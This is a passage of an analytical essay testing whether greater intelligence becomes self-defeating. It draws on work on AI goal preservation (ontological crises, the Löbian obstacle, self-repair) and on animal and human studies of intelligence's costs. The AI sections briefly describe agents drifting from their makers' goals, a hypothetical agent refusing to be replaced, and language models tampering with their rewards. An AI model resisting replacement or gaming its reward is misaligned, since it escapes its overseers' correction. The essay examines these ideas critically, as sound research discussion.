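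De Blanc works through a much smaller case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's method looks for the translation between the two models that lets each of them predict the other as accurately as possible, including both the effect of each move and what the agent will see. The best translation from ten runs of the search was:

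| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The old goal gave the right end of the corridor a value of 1 and every other square a value of 0. The translated goal does the same for the longer corridor, so the agent walks to its right end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computing for large models.

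This gives the threshold claim some support. An agent with a fixed ontology never faces the crisis, but as de Blanc notes, it isn't very powerful either. However, the crisis need not leave the agent idle. De Blanc considers it just about plausible that the agent should stand one square short of the end, because the corridor is longer than it expected. An agent that mistranslated a more important goal could be as competent as before but misaligned, pursuing something its makers did not intend.

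*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) suggests writing the goal as a description of the objects that matter, which the agent matches to parts of the model it learns. The agent could presumably search for a match again whenever the model changed. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove when an agent is guaranteed to be able to express its concepts in terms of another's, if the two make the same predictions but use different hidden variables to explain them. Roughly, a concept will translate if it accounts for everything that separate parts of a system have in common, and if an observer could work it out from any of several parts. The temperature of the air in a sealed room is an example. A thermometer at either end gives the same reading, and once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing more about the air at one end by examining the air at the other.

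De Blanc's temperature-controlling agent might therefore cope quite well with quantum physics, just as people kept heating their homes after physicists revised their idea of the atom. But the theorem assumes that the old and new models make the same predictions. An agent usually adopts a new model because it makes better predictions, so the theorem is least helpful when the old model was badly wrong.

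### Successors that an agent can't prove trustworthy

In 2013, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher Marcello Herreshoff described the Löbian obstacle, a problem for agents that take an action only if they can prove it will achieve their goal. Suppose such an agent runs a reactor that must never overheat, and it wants to hand over control to a more intelligent successor that follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms. The agent can't predict everything its successor will do, because it would have to be just as intelligent. But it knows that the successor will act only on proof. It would like to reason that whatever the successor proves is true, so the reactor will be safe.

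A theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks this step. Löb showed that if a system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true", it can also prove P. So a system that could prove "if this system proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" could also prove that 0 = 1, and would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true. The successor uses the same system as the agent, so the agent can't prove that everything the successor proves is true either.

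An agent can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms. For example, there could be six systems numbered 0 to 5, where each system after 0 consists of the one below it plus the assumption that everything the lower system proves is true. An agent using system 5 can approve a successor that uses system 4, which can approve one that uses system 3, and so on down to system 0. The agent using system 0 can't approve any successor in this way, so the chain ends after five replacements.

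The agent in this example keeps running the reactor without breaking down and refuses to be replaced. Most agents, however, do not insist on proof; engineers, for example, replace software every day based on tests. If every superintelligence did insist on proof, the obstacle might limit how far machines could improve themselves, which would be some comfort.

Something close to proof is desirable because small risks add up. A contributor to the online discussion *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* explains that the aim is to avoid a significant independent risk of disaster at each self-modification, rather than to achieve absolute safety. If each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of corrupting the agent's goal, the goal has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. A mind that often rewrites itself must therefore be extremely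 careful or have a reliable way to notice and reverse its mistakes.

This is a better argument for instability than the one about unjustified goals, because it doesn't require the machine to want to change. But a machine whose goal has drifted may be no less capable. Damage to its reasoning could make it ineffective, but its makers, or its own tests, would be more likely to detect that than a change in its goal.

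Researchers have found partial ways around the Löbian obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the problem is easier if the successor can only think and not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. If the successor must be able to act, the paper proposes replacing ordinary proof with a nonstandard kind of reasoning about what an agent may assert. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents use them to reason about themselves, and presents two logics that avoid this.

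Another approach is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. It defines an agent as trusting its later self if the agent would not prefer to modify that self, given the chance. The paper's simplest proof is about an agent that chooses in advance how to respond to every situation. If one of its plans is to rewire itself with a soldering iron, it could instead pretend to solder and then behave exactly as the rewired version would have. If rewards depend only on behaviour, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never has a reason to prefer rewiring itself.

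Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because no realistic agent can plan everything at once. They also give a proof for an agent that makes one decision at a time and knows only the rule its later self will follow. This proof is closer to the original problem but needs strong assumptions. For example, each self-modification may change only one future choice, and the agent must know how good a later choice will be without knowing what that choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They call their results mathematical sketches and expect even the improved versions they hope for to be "woefully unrealistic".

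Another comment in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* is that anyone who builds a safe self-improving AI will evidently have overcome the obstacle, perhaps as a side effect of solving some other problem.

### Whether the machine would repair itself

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that a badly designed superintelligence would notice and correct its own flaws. He is responding to stories like the one in which an AI with the goal of maximising human happiness puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He thinks these stories assume a machine that reasons with explicit statements, maximises expected utility and treats its own conclusions as beyond question. But a superintelligence, he argues, would know that its concepts were vague, its knowledge might be out of date and its reasoning sometimes had to stop early, so when its programmers told it that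 the drip must have resulted from an error, it could not coherently reply that it didn't care.

Loosemore concludes that such a machine would probably redesign itself. It would balance a great many weak constraints, as he thinks human minds do, and give a secure place to the code that checks its plans against its programmers' intentions. In one passage, though, he imagines the machine discovering the contradiction on its first day and blowing "a logical fuse", which sounds like Cegłowski's advertising software driving itself off a cliff.

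Loosemore means this to be reassuring, but it counts against the threshold claim. If a sufficiently intelligent machine finds and repairs its own incoherence, its instability is temporary, and the premise that nobody will repair the fault is false. Any reassurance must then come from the machine's goals after the repair.

Loosemore's case is weak on that point. The programmers' protest shows a mistake only if the machine's goal is to do what they meant. If its goal is to maximise some measure of happiness, it can accept that its reasoning is fallible, check again that the drip works, and still treat the protest as irrelevant. Loosemore quotes a similar warning from Yudkowsky that self-reflecting code is not "a benevolent external spirit" that will interpret its instructions kindly. A machine that repairs itself by the standard of its present goals will get better at pursuing them, whether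 or not they are good. Today's language models are neural networks, which are closer to the design Loosemore favours than to the one he attacks, and some of them still tamper with their rewards.

### From idealised agents to real ones

Some recent theorems are less alarming than they sound. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, no algorithm can decide, for every program that is safe now, whether it will still be safe after it next modifies itself. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can correctly answer, for every program, a non-trivial question about what that program computes. The paper acknowledges that self-modifying systems may nevertheless be safe. Similarly, an agent may keep its goals even if it can't prove that it will.

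A system can also get worse at serving its makers' purpose without changing its goals. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows how a self-improving agent's true performance can fall because the measure it uses to choose improvements differs from the real objective.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the theorems about goal preservation as conditional results for idealised agents. It also cites experiments in which alignment-related behaviour shifted over a limited series of updates. Nobody yet knows what will happen when systems built on language models repeatedly revise how they improve themselves.

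Real systems differ from the idealised agents in ways that support both sides of the argument. A language model avoids the Löbian obstacle and the ontological crisis in their original forms, because it does not need a proof before it acts and has no handwritten utility function that a better theory of physics could leave undefined. But the proof that a rational agent will protect its goals assumes that the agent has clear goals and foresees the effects of changing them, and a language model may not meet either condition.

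## Evolution and animal studies: what intelligence costs and when it pays

Animals have had brains for more than 500 million years, yet few species are highly intelligent. One might expect many more to be if extra intelligence were always an advantage, and the biologist Ernst Mayr thought their rarity significant. In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1995), he and the astronomer Carl Sagan argued over whether searches for signals from other civilisations were likely to succeed. Sagan was hopeful, but Mayr put the chance of success at practically zero, mainly because he thought high intelligence hardly ever evolves.

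Mayr's evidence was the history of life on Earth. Life appeared about 3.8 billion years ago, and for 2 billion years it consisted only of simple cells. Animals later branched into 60 to 80 major lineages. High intelligence emerged in only one of these, the chordates, and in only one of about 24 orders of mammals within it. Mayr estimated that as many as 50 billion species may have existed, of which only one founded a civilisation. Eyes, by contrast, evolved independently scores of times.

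Mayr could think of only two explanations for why high intelligence is so rare. Natural selection might not favour it, since millions of species get along fine without it, or it might be extraordinarily hard to acquire. He found even moderate intelligence only in birds and mammals, which he attributed to how much energy brains need. Human ancestors may also have had to leave the trees before mothers' arms were free to carry helpless infants whose brains were still growing.

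Sagan replied that intelligence is generally an advantage ("it is better to be smart than to be stupid"), and that the fossil record shows an overall trend towards it. Even if each route to intelligence is unlikely, he argued, there may be a great many of them. Mayr answered that bacteria, fungi and plants should then have become smart too. Sagan pointed out that some ancient single-celled organisms did, in a sense, because people are descended from them. He also accused Mayr of using Earth's example selectively. If one planet is enough to generalise from, Earth suggests that a planet full of species will produce a civilisation well within its star's lifetime; otherwise, Mayr's figure of one in 50 billion is worthless.

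Sagan made the stronger case in this exchange. Species share ancestors and compete with each other, so 50 billion species are not 50 billion independent chances for intelligence to evolve. The first species to become intelligent may also prevent others from doing so. Sagan made a similar point about civilisations, suggesting that the Aztecs might eventually have built radio telescopes if Europeans had not destroyed their society. But Mayr was right that evolution does not make intelligence inevitable.

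Rarity doesn't show whether a trait is harmful or just hard to evolve. Elephants are the only living animals with trunks like theirs, but that isn't evidence that trunks harm them. If Mayr's second explanation is correct, high intelligence is hard to reach by natural selection, and engineers may have an easier route. His first explanation is closer to the threshold claim, but it concerns fitness, meaning success in leaving surviving offspring. Bacteria can be very fit without thinking, but it doesn't follow that a more intelligent ape would be less fit than a less intelligent one, let alone that its mind would fail.

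### The "lethal mutation"

Mayr's argument is now better known in a more alarming form, from the linguist Noam Chomsky's talk *Human intelligence and the environment* (2010). Chomsky said that Mayr had considered intelligence "a kind of lethal mutation". In his account, Mayr measured success by numbers, and observed that bacteria and beetles thrive while animals become less successful as they become more intelligent. According to Chomsky, Mayr added that the average species lasts about 100,000 years, roughly as long as modern humans had existed.

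Neither the phrase "lethal mutation" nor the beetles appear in the debate. Mayr does give 100,000 years as the average lifespan of a species, but he uses it to estimate how many species have ever lived, not to predict when humans will die out. The closest he comes to a prediction is his remark that civilisations are inevitably short-lived. In an essay in The Massachusetts Review, Chomsky introduces "lethal mutation" with "in other words" after summarising Mayr, which suggests that the phrase is Chomsky's own. Mayr may have used it when he wrote about intelligence in 1992 and 1994, but it is a mistake to cite the debate for it.

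Chomsky may still be right that human intelligence will prove lethal. His main example is climate change. He describes company executives who know that climate change threatens their own grandchildren but campaign against action anyway, because a chief executive who took account of harm to outsiders would soon lose the job. These executives are effectively pursuing a narrow goal at other people's expense, which is much closer to what Bostrom fears from a superintelligence than to what Cegłowski hopes for.

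### What a brain costs

Biologists usually explain why a useful trait stops short of its maximum by looking for a trade-off. A wider pelvis, for example, would make childbirth safer but walking upright less efficient. Intelligence involves several such trade-offs. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) reports that the human brain makes up only 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. In newborns the figure is about 60%, so a growing brain competes with the mother's own needs. The brain, heart, gut, kidneys and liver together account for 70% of the energy a resting body uses, which leaves little room to enlarge one of them without shrinking another or finding more food. Bats that hunt in uncluttered places, where hunting is less mentally demanding, have relatively small brains.

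A simple calculation shows how such a trade-off produces a threshold. Suppose an animal divides two units of energy between its brain and its gut, and each organ adds the square root of its share to the animal's fitness. An even split gives a fitness of 1 + 1 = 2. If the animal moves half a unit from its gut to its brain, it becomes more intelligent, but its fitness falls to about 1.93 because the brain's contribution rises by 0.22 while the gut's falls by 0.29.

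Defenders of the threshold claim are right that, past some point, extra intelligence can be maladaptive in the biologist's sense. But that point depends on how much energy is available. With four units of energy, the animal could give three to its brain and one to its gut, for a fitness of about 2.73. Its brain would then use twice as much energy as the brain that used too much before, and its gut would get no less than it did at the start.

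Other trade-offs would remain even if energy were unlimited, because they are part of the task. Suppose a bird takes five seconds to fly from one bush to the next, and after *t* seconds at a bush it has eaten a fraction 1 − e<sup>−0.6*t*</sup> of the berries. The berries become harder to find as the bird eats them, so it should leave when its rate of eating has dropped to the highest average rate it can achieve, including flying time. Here that happens after about 2.9 seconds, and the bird eats about 6.3 bushes' worth of berries a minute. If it stays at each bush for only one second, it gets 4.5, and if it stays for ten seconds, it gets 4.0. A graph of berries eaten per minute against time spent at each bush is therefore shaped like an upside-down U. People face the same problem when they decide how long to keep looking for a better job or a better proof.

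Drugs that improve concentration sometimes have similar effects. Randall, Shneerson and File found in 2005 that modafinil, which keeps people awake and alert, improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In 2009, Farah and colleagues gave people amphetamines before a test that involved finding links between words. The drugs improved the performance of people who usually did badly and worsened that of people who usually did well.

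Memory may also have an optimum. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limits but who had trouble recognising faces. Shereshevskii complained that faces were always changing, because he noticed every shift of expression. One interpretation is that a mind struggles to pick out what matters when it keeps every detail.

This is probably the best evidence in biology that a mental ability can be self-defeating. But focus and memory are only components of intelligence, and having too much of one is not the same as being too intelligent. A more intelligent bird would know when to leave a bush, rather than stay longest at each one. Shereshevskii's difficulty with faces likewise shows that his ability to generalise had not kept up with his memory.

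### Whether an old limit still applies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a test for any drug or genetic change that is supposed to improve people. If it would be so beneficial, they ask, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" This test, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge, develops an idea from Bostrom and Sandberg. Their paper *The Wisdom of Nature* aimed to explain what is sensible in the feeling that nature knows best, and where that feeling misleads. A proposal can meet the challenge in three ways.

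First, the trade-off may have changed. Human ancestors were often short of food, so a brain that burned more energy could be a serious liability. In a rich country, the main drawback might be having to eat more. Caesarean sections have loosened the limit that the birth canal places on babies' head size, and a longer childhood is much less dangerous than it used to be. The benefits of intelligence have changed as well, since skills such as algebra are more useful now than they were to hunter-gatherers.

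Second, natural selection may have been unable to produce the trait. It can't start from a goal and work backwards, and it lacks many of the materials and tools that engineers use. Bostrom and colleagues advise against relying on this answer too readily, because evolution has often done with primitive means what engineers can't do with modern technology.

Third, the trait may reduce fitness but still be worth having. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, but people care about other things. Someone might gladly accept a change that made them better at mathematics but slightly less fertile.

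The challenge can also count against an improvement. Drugs such as modafinil let people sleep less, but sleep has functions besides saving energy, and scientists do not fully understand them. Even if plentiful food means people no longer need to save energy, that is not enough to show that they can safely sleep less.

A sceptic about superintelligence can likewise argue that animals may be no more intelligent than they are for some undiscovered reason that would apply to machines too. This is a fair worry, but it becomes less plausible as biologists find ordinary reasons for the limit. One way to look for them is to breed more intelligent animals and see what goes wrong.

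### Breeding better learners

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for better learning. They let the flies explore two fruit jellies, orange and pineapple, one of which contained bitter quinine. Later they offered both jellies without the quinine and bred only from eggs laid on the fruit that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which fruit to avoid therefore left more descendants, and after about 15 generations these populations learned markedly better. In 2003, Mery and Kawecki reported that when food was scarce, larvae from the improved populations competed less successfully than larvae from ordinary ones.

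Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, looked for disadvantages later in life in flies bred to learn better. These flies' lives were 15% shorter on average than those of unselected flies, and the females laid slightly fewer eggs in old age. Selection for learning had no effect on how many eggs developed into adults, how fast they developed or how well the flies withstood drying out. The researchers then tested flies bred for long life. When young, these flies learned almost 40% less well than ordinary flies, though the difference disappeared with age. Because the trade-off appeared in both directions, it is unlikely to be an accident of one breeding programme.

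Fruit fly populations whose larvae had evolved to cope with poor food were also worse learners, according to *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008). *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, a review of the fruit fly experiments, suggests that trade-offs like these could explain why flies have not evolved to learn as well as they could.

The drawbacks of better learning vary widely between species. *What are the costs of learning* describes parasitic wasps that researchers bred to learn quickly. They lived as long as ordinary wasps and were as fertile. The only sign of a drawback was that their learning gradually returned to its original level once the researchers stopped selecting for it. Male roundworms bred to learn smells were less active and survived less well, but they fathered more offspring, so it isn't clear that they were less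 fit.

If intelligence became self-defeating within the range of these experiments, selection for better learning should eventually have produced flies that learned worse, or that learned well but behaved erratically. No one reported either result. Better learning came with shorter lives and weaker larvae, but the flies could still learn well.

### Bigger brains in guppies

The most informative experiments used guppies, small tropical fish that breed quickly. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues started with three separate groups of 75 breeding pairs. They could measure a fish's brain only by dissecting it, so they let each pair breed first. They then compared the weight of the parents' brains with the weight expected for their body length. They bred large-brained lines from the offspring of the 20% of pairs with the largest brains for their size, and small-brained lines from the offspring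 of the 20% with the smallest. Within two generations, the large-brained fish had brains 9% larger than the small-brained fish, relative to their bodies. By the fifth generation, the difference was about 15%, and the large-brained fish had about 12% more neurons.

In the first results, published in 2013, large-brained females did better at a task that involved telling different numbers of objects apart. The large-brained fish also produced fewer offspring and had smaller guts. Researchers later found that part of their immune system was weaker.

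Other biologists doubted that the experiment had linked brain size to intelligence. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their interpretation against one such challenge, from Susan Healy and Candy Rowe. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) reported further support in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, finding that large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster than small-brained males. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports no difference in how large-brained and small-brained fish approached a task in which 96 females had to keep relearning which choice brought food. Larger brains seem to have helped with some kinds of learning and not others.

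Two further experiments measured survival, with opposite results. Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, built six artificial streams and put 800 guppies in each, with equal numbers of each sex and brain type. After six weeks, they added a pike cichlid, a natural predator of guppies, to each stream and counted survivors weekly for about three months. In *Large brains, short life* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm, 2019), each fish lived alone in a tank with nearly unlimited food until it died.

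| Measure | Small-brained fish | Large-brained fish |
|---|---|---|
| Females that survived the predator | 43.6% | 50.2% |
| Males that survived the predator | 40.0% | 38.3% |
| Average lifespan alone in a tank | 1,274 days | 1,044 days |

In the streams, a larger brain made a female about 15% more likely to survive to the end. The males gained nothing, perhaps because large-brained males are also more colourful and so easier for a predator to see. In the tanks, the large-brained fish of both sexes lived about 18% shorter lives. (The paper's summary gives this as 22%, which is how much longer the small-brained fish lived.)

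The difference makes sense if large brains help a fish avoid danger but leave less energy for repairing its body. A fish alone in a tank would have less energy for repair and hardly any use for its large brain. In the streams, more than half of the fish disappeared within about three months of the predator's arrival, so few guppies there would live long enough to suffer from faster ageing. The same brain can therefore be adaptive in one environment and maladaptive in another.

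The guppy results are also relevant to the pathology version of the threshold claim, in which intelligent minds become distressed and break down. Large-brained fish of both sexes explored more and had a weaker hormonal response to stress, the opposite of what one would expect if larger brains made fish anxious. However, stress hormones in guppies are weak evidence about despair in a mind capable of philosophy.

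It is unclear how far these findings extend beyond guppies. National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* quotes Leslie Aiello, an anthropologist who helped develop the idea of an evolutionary trade-off between brain size and gut size. She was wary of generalising from the fish because different species seem to make different trade-offs for large brains, and she wanted to see similar experiments on mammals such as mice.

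### Clever animals in the wild

Breeding experiments can show cause and effect, but laboratory animals don't have to find their own food. Several teams have therefore tested wild animals and followed what happened to them, with conflicting results.

In some wild birds, individuals that do better on cognitive tests raise more young or live longer. Ashton and colleagues (2018) tested 56 wild Australian magpies on self-control, spatial memory and two kinds of learning, and found that females that did better raised more young. Mountain chickadees hide thousands of seeds in autumn and have to find them in winter. Sonnenberg and colleagues (2019) tested their memory with sets of feeders, where each bird could get food from only one feeder and had to remember which. Young birds with better spatial memory were more likely to survive their first winter. Welklin and colleagues (2024) found that chickadees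 with better spatial memory also lived longer.

The results for great tits were more mixed. In a 2012 study, Cole and colleagues briefly took wild birds into captivity, gave them a puzzle with food as the prize, and then followed their breeding. Females that solved the puzzle laid more eggs, but solvers were also more likely to abandon their nests, apparently because they were more sensitive to disturbance. The two effects worked against each other, so solvers had no clear advantage overall.

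Bumblebees that learned quickly brought less food back to their colony over their lifetimes than slow learners did. Evans, Smith and Raine (2017) tested how fast bees learned which colour of artificial flower contained sugar, then tracked them as they foraged outdoors. The fast learners did not collect food at a higher rate, and they stopped foraging after fewer days.

Madden and colleagues report a similar result in pheasants in *The quick are the dead* (2018). They tested 154 chicks before releasing them into the wild. The chicks learned which of two options held food, then had to adjust when the researchers swapped them. Birds that were slow to adjust were more likely to be alive at four months old. Learning the original rule quickly helped heavy birds survive, but among light birds the slow learners did better. Birds that were slow to adjust to the swap had also explored less as chicks,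 so they may have survived by being cautious and sticking to habits that worked.

The findings disagree partly because these tests measure different things. Spatial memory is valuable to a chickadee, which may starve if it forgets where it put its food, while a pheasant may gain little from changing its mind quickly. Test scores may also partly reflect boldness or hunger, and good physical condition may help an animal both learn better and survive longer, even if learning better doesn't help it survive.

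The pheasant and bumblebee results don't show a threshold above which intelligence becomes harmful. Evidence for a threshold would show success rising with intelligence up to some level and then falling, with the cleverest animals doing worse than the moderately clever ones. In the pheasants, slower learners did better than faster ones across the ordinary range of ability. If that were a general law about intelligence, pheasants would do best with as little of it as possible, but the magpies and chickadees are evidence against such a law.

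### Parrots in captivity

Captive parrots are the closest animal example of intelligence accompanying distress. Many develop stereotypic behaviour, repetitive actions with no apparent purpose, such as pacing or chewing the cage bars. Some pull out their own feathers. Mellor and colleagues (2021) gathered data on such behaviour in 1,378 pet parrots of 50 species, and on how many eggs hatched for more than 10,000 breeding pairs. They compared species and accounted for similarities between closely related ones.

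Species with larger brains for their body size were more prone to every form of stereotypic behaviour except feather-damaging, which was most common in species whose natural food takes a lot of handling, such as nuts and seeds with hard shells. Brain size also did not explain poor breeding, which was most common in species with small captive populations. Large brains were therefore associated with one kind of abnormal behaviour but not with a general failure to cope.

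Mellor and colleagues interpret the result as a need for mental stimulation that a cage does not meet. This does not imply that large-brained parrots are unstable, since their wild relatives have equally large brains and live in settings that keep them busy. The study also compares species, using brain size as a proxy for intelligence, so it doesn't show that the most intelligent birds within a species suffer most.

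A defender of the threshold claim could still argue from the parrots that if more intelligent minds need more stimulation, a superintelligence might never get enough. It would have no natural habitat, and any task people gave it might be as dull to it as a bare cage is to a macaw. But this assumes that greater intelligence always brings a greater need for stimulation. Parrots that were motivated to explore and manipulate things presumably found more food, so the drive could evolve along with the ability. A chess program can play the same opening a million times without ill effect, because its designers gave it the ability to play without anything that makes repetition unpleasant. Evidence from parrots can't settle whether a system trained on human writing could pick up something like boredom.

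### Which costs a machine would pay

Most of the drawbacks of intelligence in these studies are biological. A machine has no gut to shrink, no immune system to weaken, no birth canal to fit through, and no long childhood in which it depends on its parents. Its hardware wears out, but its owners can copy the software to new hardware. A fruit fly's 15% shorter life is therefore almost no evidence of how long an intelligent machine would last.

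Machines need much more energy than brains do, but they get it differently. A guppy with a larger brain has to take the extra energy from the rest of its body, whereas a company with a larger model can buy more electricity, and will do so as long as the model earns, or is expected to earn, enough to justify the expense. Energy may limit how intelligent a system its owners can afford, but the expense does not make the system malfunction. This is the main way in which the limits on animal intelligence fail to carry over to machines, and an especially clear case of the altered trade-offs that Bostrom and colleagues describe.

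The trade-offs that come from the task itself do apply to AI. Like the bird at the bush, an AI agent must decide when to stop working on one approach and try another, and like the pheasants, it can revise its beliefs too quickly or too slowly. Even with a perfect record of its past actions, it still has to find the relevant part. If greater intelligence made an agent tend to deliberate too long or pursue too many possibilities, the result would resemble the version of the threshold claim in which an agent keeps acting but achieves little. The animal studies don't show that intelligence has this effect. An agent that is better at solving problems should, if anything, be better at managing these trade-offs, but that prediction needs to be tested on AI systems rather than animals.

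Sceptics also have a reason to give limited weight to the absence of breakdowns in animals. Every fly and guppy in these experiments descended from animals whose minds worked well enough for them to breed. Natural selection had been removing unstable minds long before researchers began selecting for clever ones, and a few generations of breeding, with changes in brain size of around 10% to 15%, may be too little to undo that. An artificial mind has no such ancestry. Its developers do carry out a kind of selection by discarding versions that fail, but they can discard only those whose failures they notice.

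## Population studies: whether highly intelligent people fare worse

People are a better test of the threshold claim than guppies, because their range of intelligence includes history's great scientists and a doctor can ask them whether they are in despair. But researchers can't easily find highly intelligent people to study without introducing selection bias, which distorts results when the way they pick people is linked to the outcome they are measuring.

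Parents and teachers often ask for an IQ test because a child seems troubled. Suppose 10% of very intelligent children are anxious, the same rate as among other children, but 30% of the anxious ones take a test, compared with 10% of the rest. Out of every 1,000 very intelligent children, 30 anxious ones and 90 others would take a test. A psychologist who studied only those 120 would find that 25% were anxious, and might wrongly conclude that their intelligence was the cause.

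Studies of whole populations avoid this problem because they include clever people who never had a reason to take a test. Many of the best come from Norway and Sweden, where the armed forces tested nearly every young man for decades and researchers can match the scores to medical records. These studies deserve much more weight than surveys of groups such as Mensa, a society for people with high IQs.

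### Mental disorders

Nordmo, Sunde and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders*, studied 272,351 Norwegian men born in the 1970s, about 96% of those eligible. At about 18, the men took timed tests of pattern reasoning, arithmetic and vocabulary. The armed forces combined the results into a score from 1 to 9, in which each step equals 7.5 IQ points and a 9 means roughly the top 4%. The researchers then checked which men a general practitioner or emergency doctor had diagnosed with a mental disorder between the ages of 36 and 40.

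About 19% of the men received a diagnosis. The share fell steadily from 30% among men with the lowest score to 10% among men with the highest. Each step up the scale was associated with 16% lower odds of a diagnosis. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 10% risk means odds of 1 to 9.) Nordmo and colleagues looked specifically for an increase in disorders at very high levels of ability and didn't find one.

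Intelligent men might be healthier only because they tend to come from better-off families. The researchers tested this by comparing brothers among the 87,583 men who had at least one full brother in the data. Within families, each step up in intelligence was still associated with 10% lower odds. The benefit may be somewhat larger, because the comparison also adjusted for education, which may be one way intelligence protects people.

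The results for suicide attempts are especially relevant to the idea that a very intelligent mind would despair. Each extra step was associated with 29% lower odds of a recorded attempt across all the men, and 17% lower odds when brothers were compared. For depression, the odds were 13% and 6% lower.

Intelligent men may be less willing to see a doctor about their mental health, which would make them look healthier than they are. The study also left out women. *School achievement in adolescence and the risk of mental disorders*, a study of all 1,070,880 people born in Finland between 1980 and 2000, included both sexes and used diagnoses from specialist care, but it measured school grades rather than intelligence. People with better grades had a lower risk of every kind of mental disorder in the study except eating disorders, which were more common among them.

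The largest study to single out people with very high scores used UK Biobank, a health database of more than 500,000 volunteers who joined between the ages of 40 and 69. *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders* (Williams, Peyre and colleagues, 2022) compared 16,137 people who scored at least 2 SD above the British average, equivalent to an IQ of 130, with 236,273 people who scored within 2 SD of it. The odds of general anxiety were 0.69 times as high in the top group, and those of post-traumatic stress disorder were 0.67 times as high. If 10% of the average group had general anxiety, about 7% of the top group would. People in the top group were also less neurotic and less likely to feel isolated. The two groups did not differ significantly in other mental disorders, including depression.

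People in the top group had 1.13 times the odds of having an allergy and 1.93 times the odds of being short-sighted. They had experienced less abuse and trauma, which may partly explain why fewer of them had post-traumatic stress disorder.

UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and better off than other Britons. About 6% of those with usable scores were in the top group, where a bell curve would put only about 2% of the population. Williams and colleagues used census data to work out what counted as a high score in the whole country, but they couldn't correct for the absence of very intelligent people who were too unwell to volunteer. The study is therefore weaker evidence than the Norwegian one, though the two broadly agree.

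Studies of children have found similar results. Tourreix, Besançon and Gonthier (2023), in *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, reviewed 240 articles and concluded that gifted children are no more anxious or depressed than others. In one of the larger studies, 584 children with IQs of at least 130 scored lower on anxiety than 4,923 other children. The evidence on worry is less clear. One study found that gifted children worried excessively, but another found that high intelligence may protect against worry.

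### Bipolar disorder

The main exception is bipolar disorder, which involves periods of mania (abnormally high mood and energy) and usually periods of depression. It is the best human evidence for the pathology version of the threshold claim.

MacCabe, Lambe and colleagues (2010), in *Excellent school performance at age 16 and risk of adult bipolar disorder*, followed more than 700,000 pupils who finished compulsory schooling in Sweden between 1988 and 1997, after excluding those who had a parent born abroad or already had a psychotic illness. Over an average of nine and a half years, 280 of them entered hospital with bipolar disorder. Pupils with grades more than 2 SD above average had 3.8 times the risk of average pupils, or 3.3 times after adjustment for their parents' education and other differences. Pupils with grades more than 2 SD below average had about twice the risk.

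Only 12 of the 9,427 top pupils entered hospital with the disorder. At the rate for average pupils, about three would have, so the excess is about nine people.

A much larger Swedish study, *Is bipolar disorder more common in highly intelligent people?* (Gale, Batty and colleagues, 2013), measured intelligence directly. It followed 1,049,607 men for an average of nearly 23 years after they took the army's tests at about 18. Of these men, 3,174 were hospitalized with bipolar disorder, and the risk fell as intelligence rose. But Gale and colleagues had predicted that any extra risk among very intelligent men would be for "pure" bipolar disorder, meaning that the man had no other psychiatric diagnosis except depression. About a third of the cases were pure, and for these the risk did not keep falling as intelligence rose.

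The table shows how many people per 10,000 entered hospital in each study. The rates in the second study are higher partly because it followed people for more than twice as long.

| Study and disorder | Lowest scorers | Average scorers | Highest scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacCabe and colleagues: bipolar disorder, by school grades | 6.3 | 3.5 | 12.7 |
| Gale and colleagues: any bipolar disorder, by IQ | 54.3 | 27.6 | 23.6 |
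| Gale and colleagues: pure bipolar disorder, by IQ | 14.0 | 9.3 | 10.6 |

After adjustment for family background and other differences, the most intelligent men had practically the average risk of pure bipolar disorder (1.03 times the average, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.38). When Gale and colleagues narrowed the definition to also exclude men who had ever been diagnosed with depression, the risk was 24% above average for the most intelligent men and 56% above average for the least intelligent. They concluded that high intelligence may be a risk factor for the pure form.

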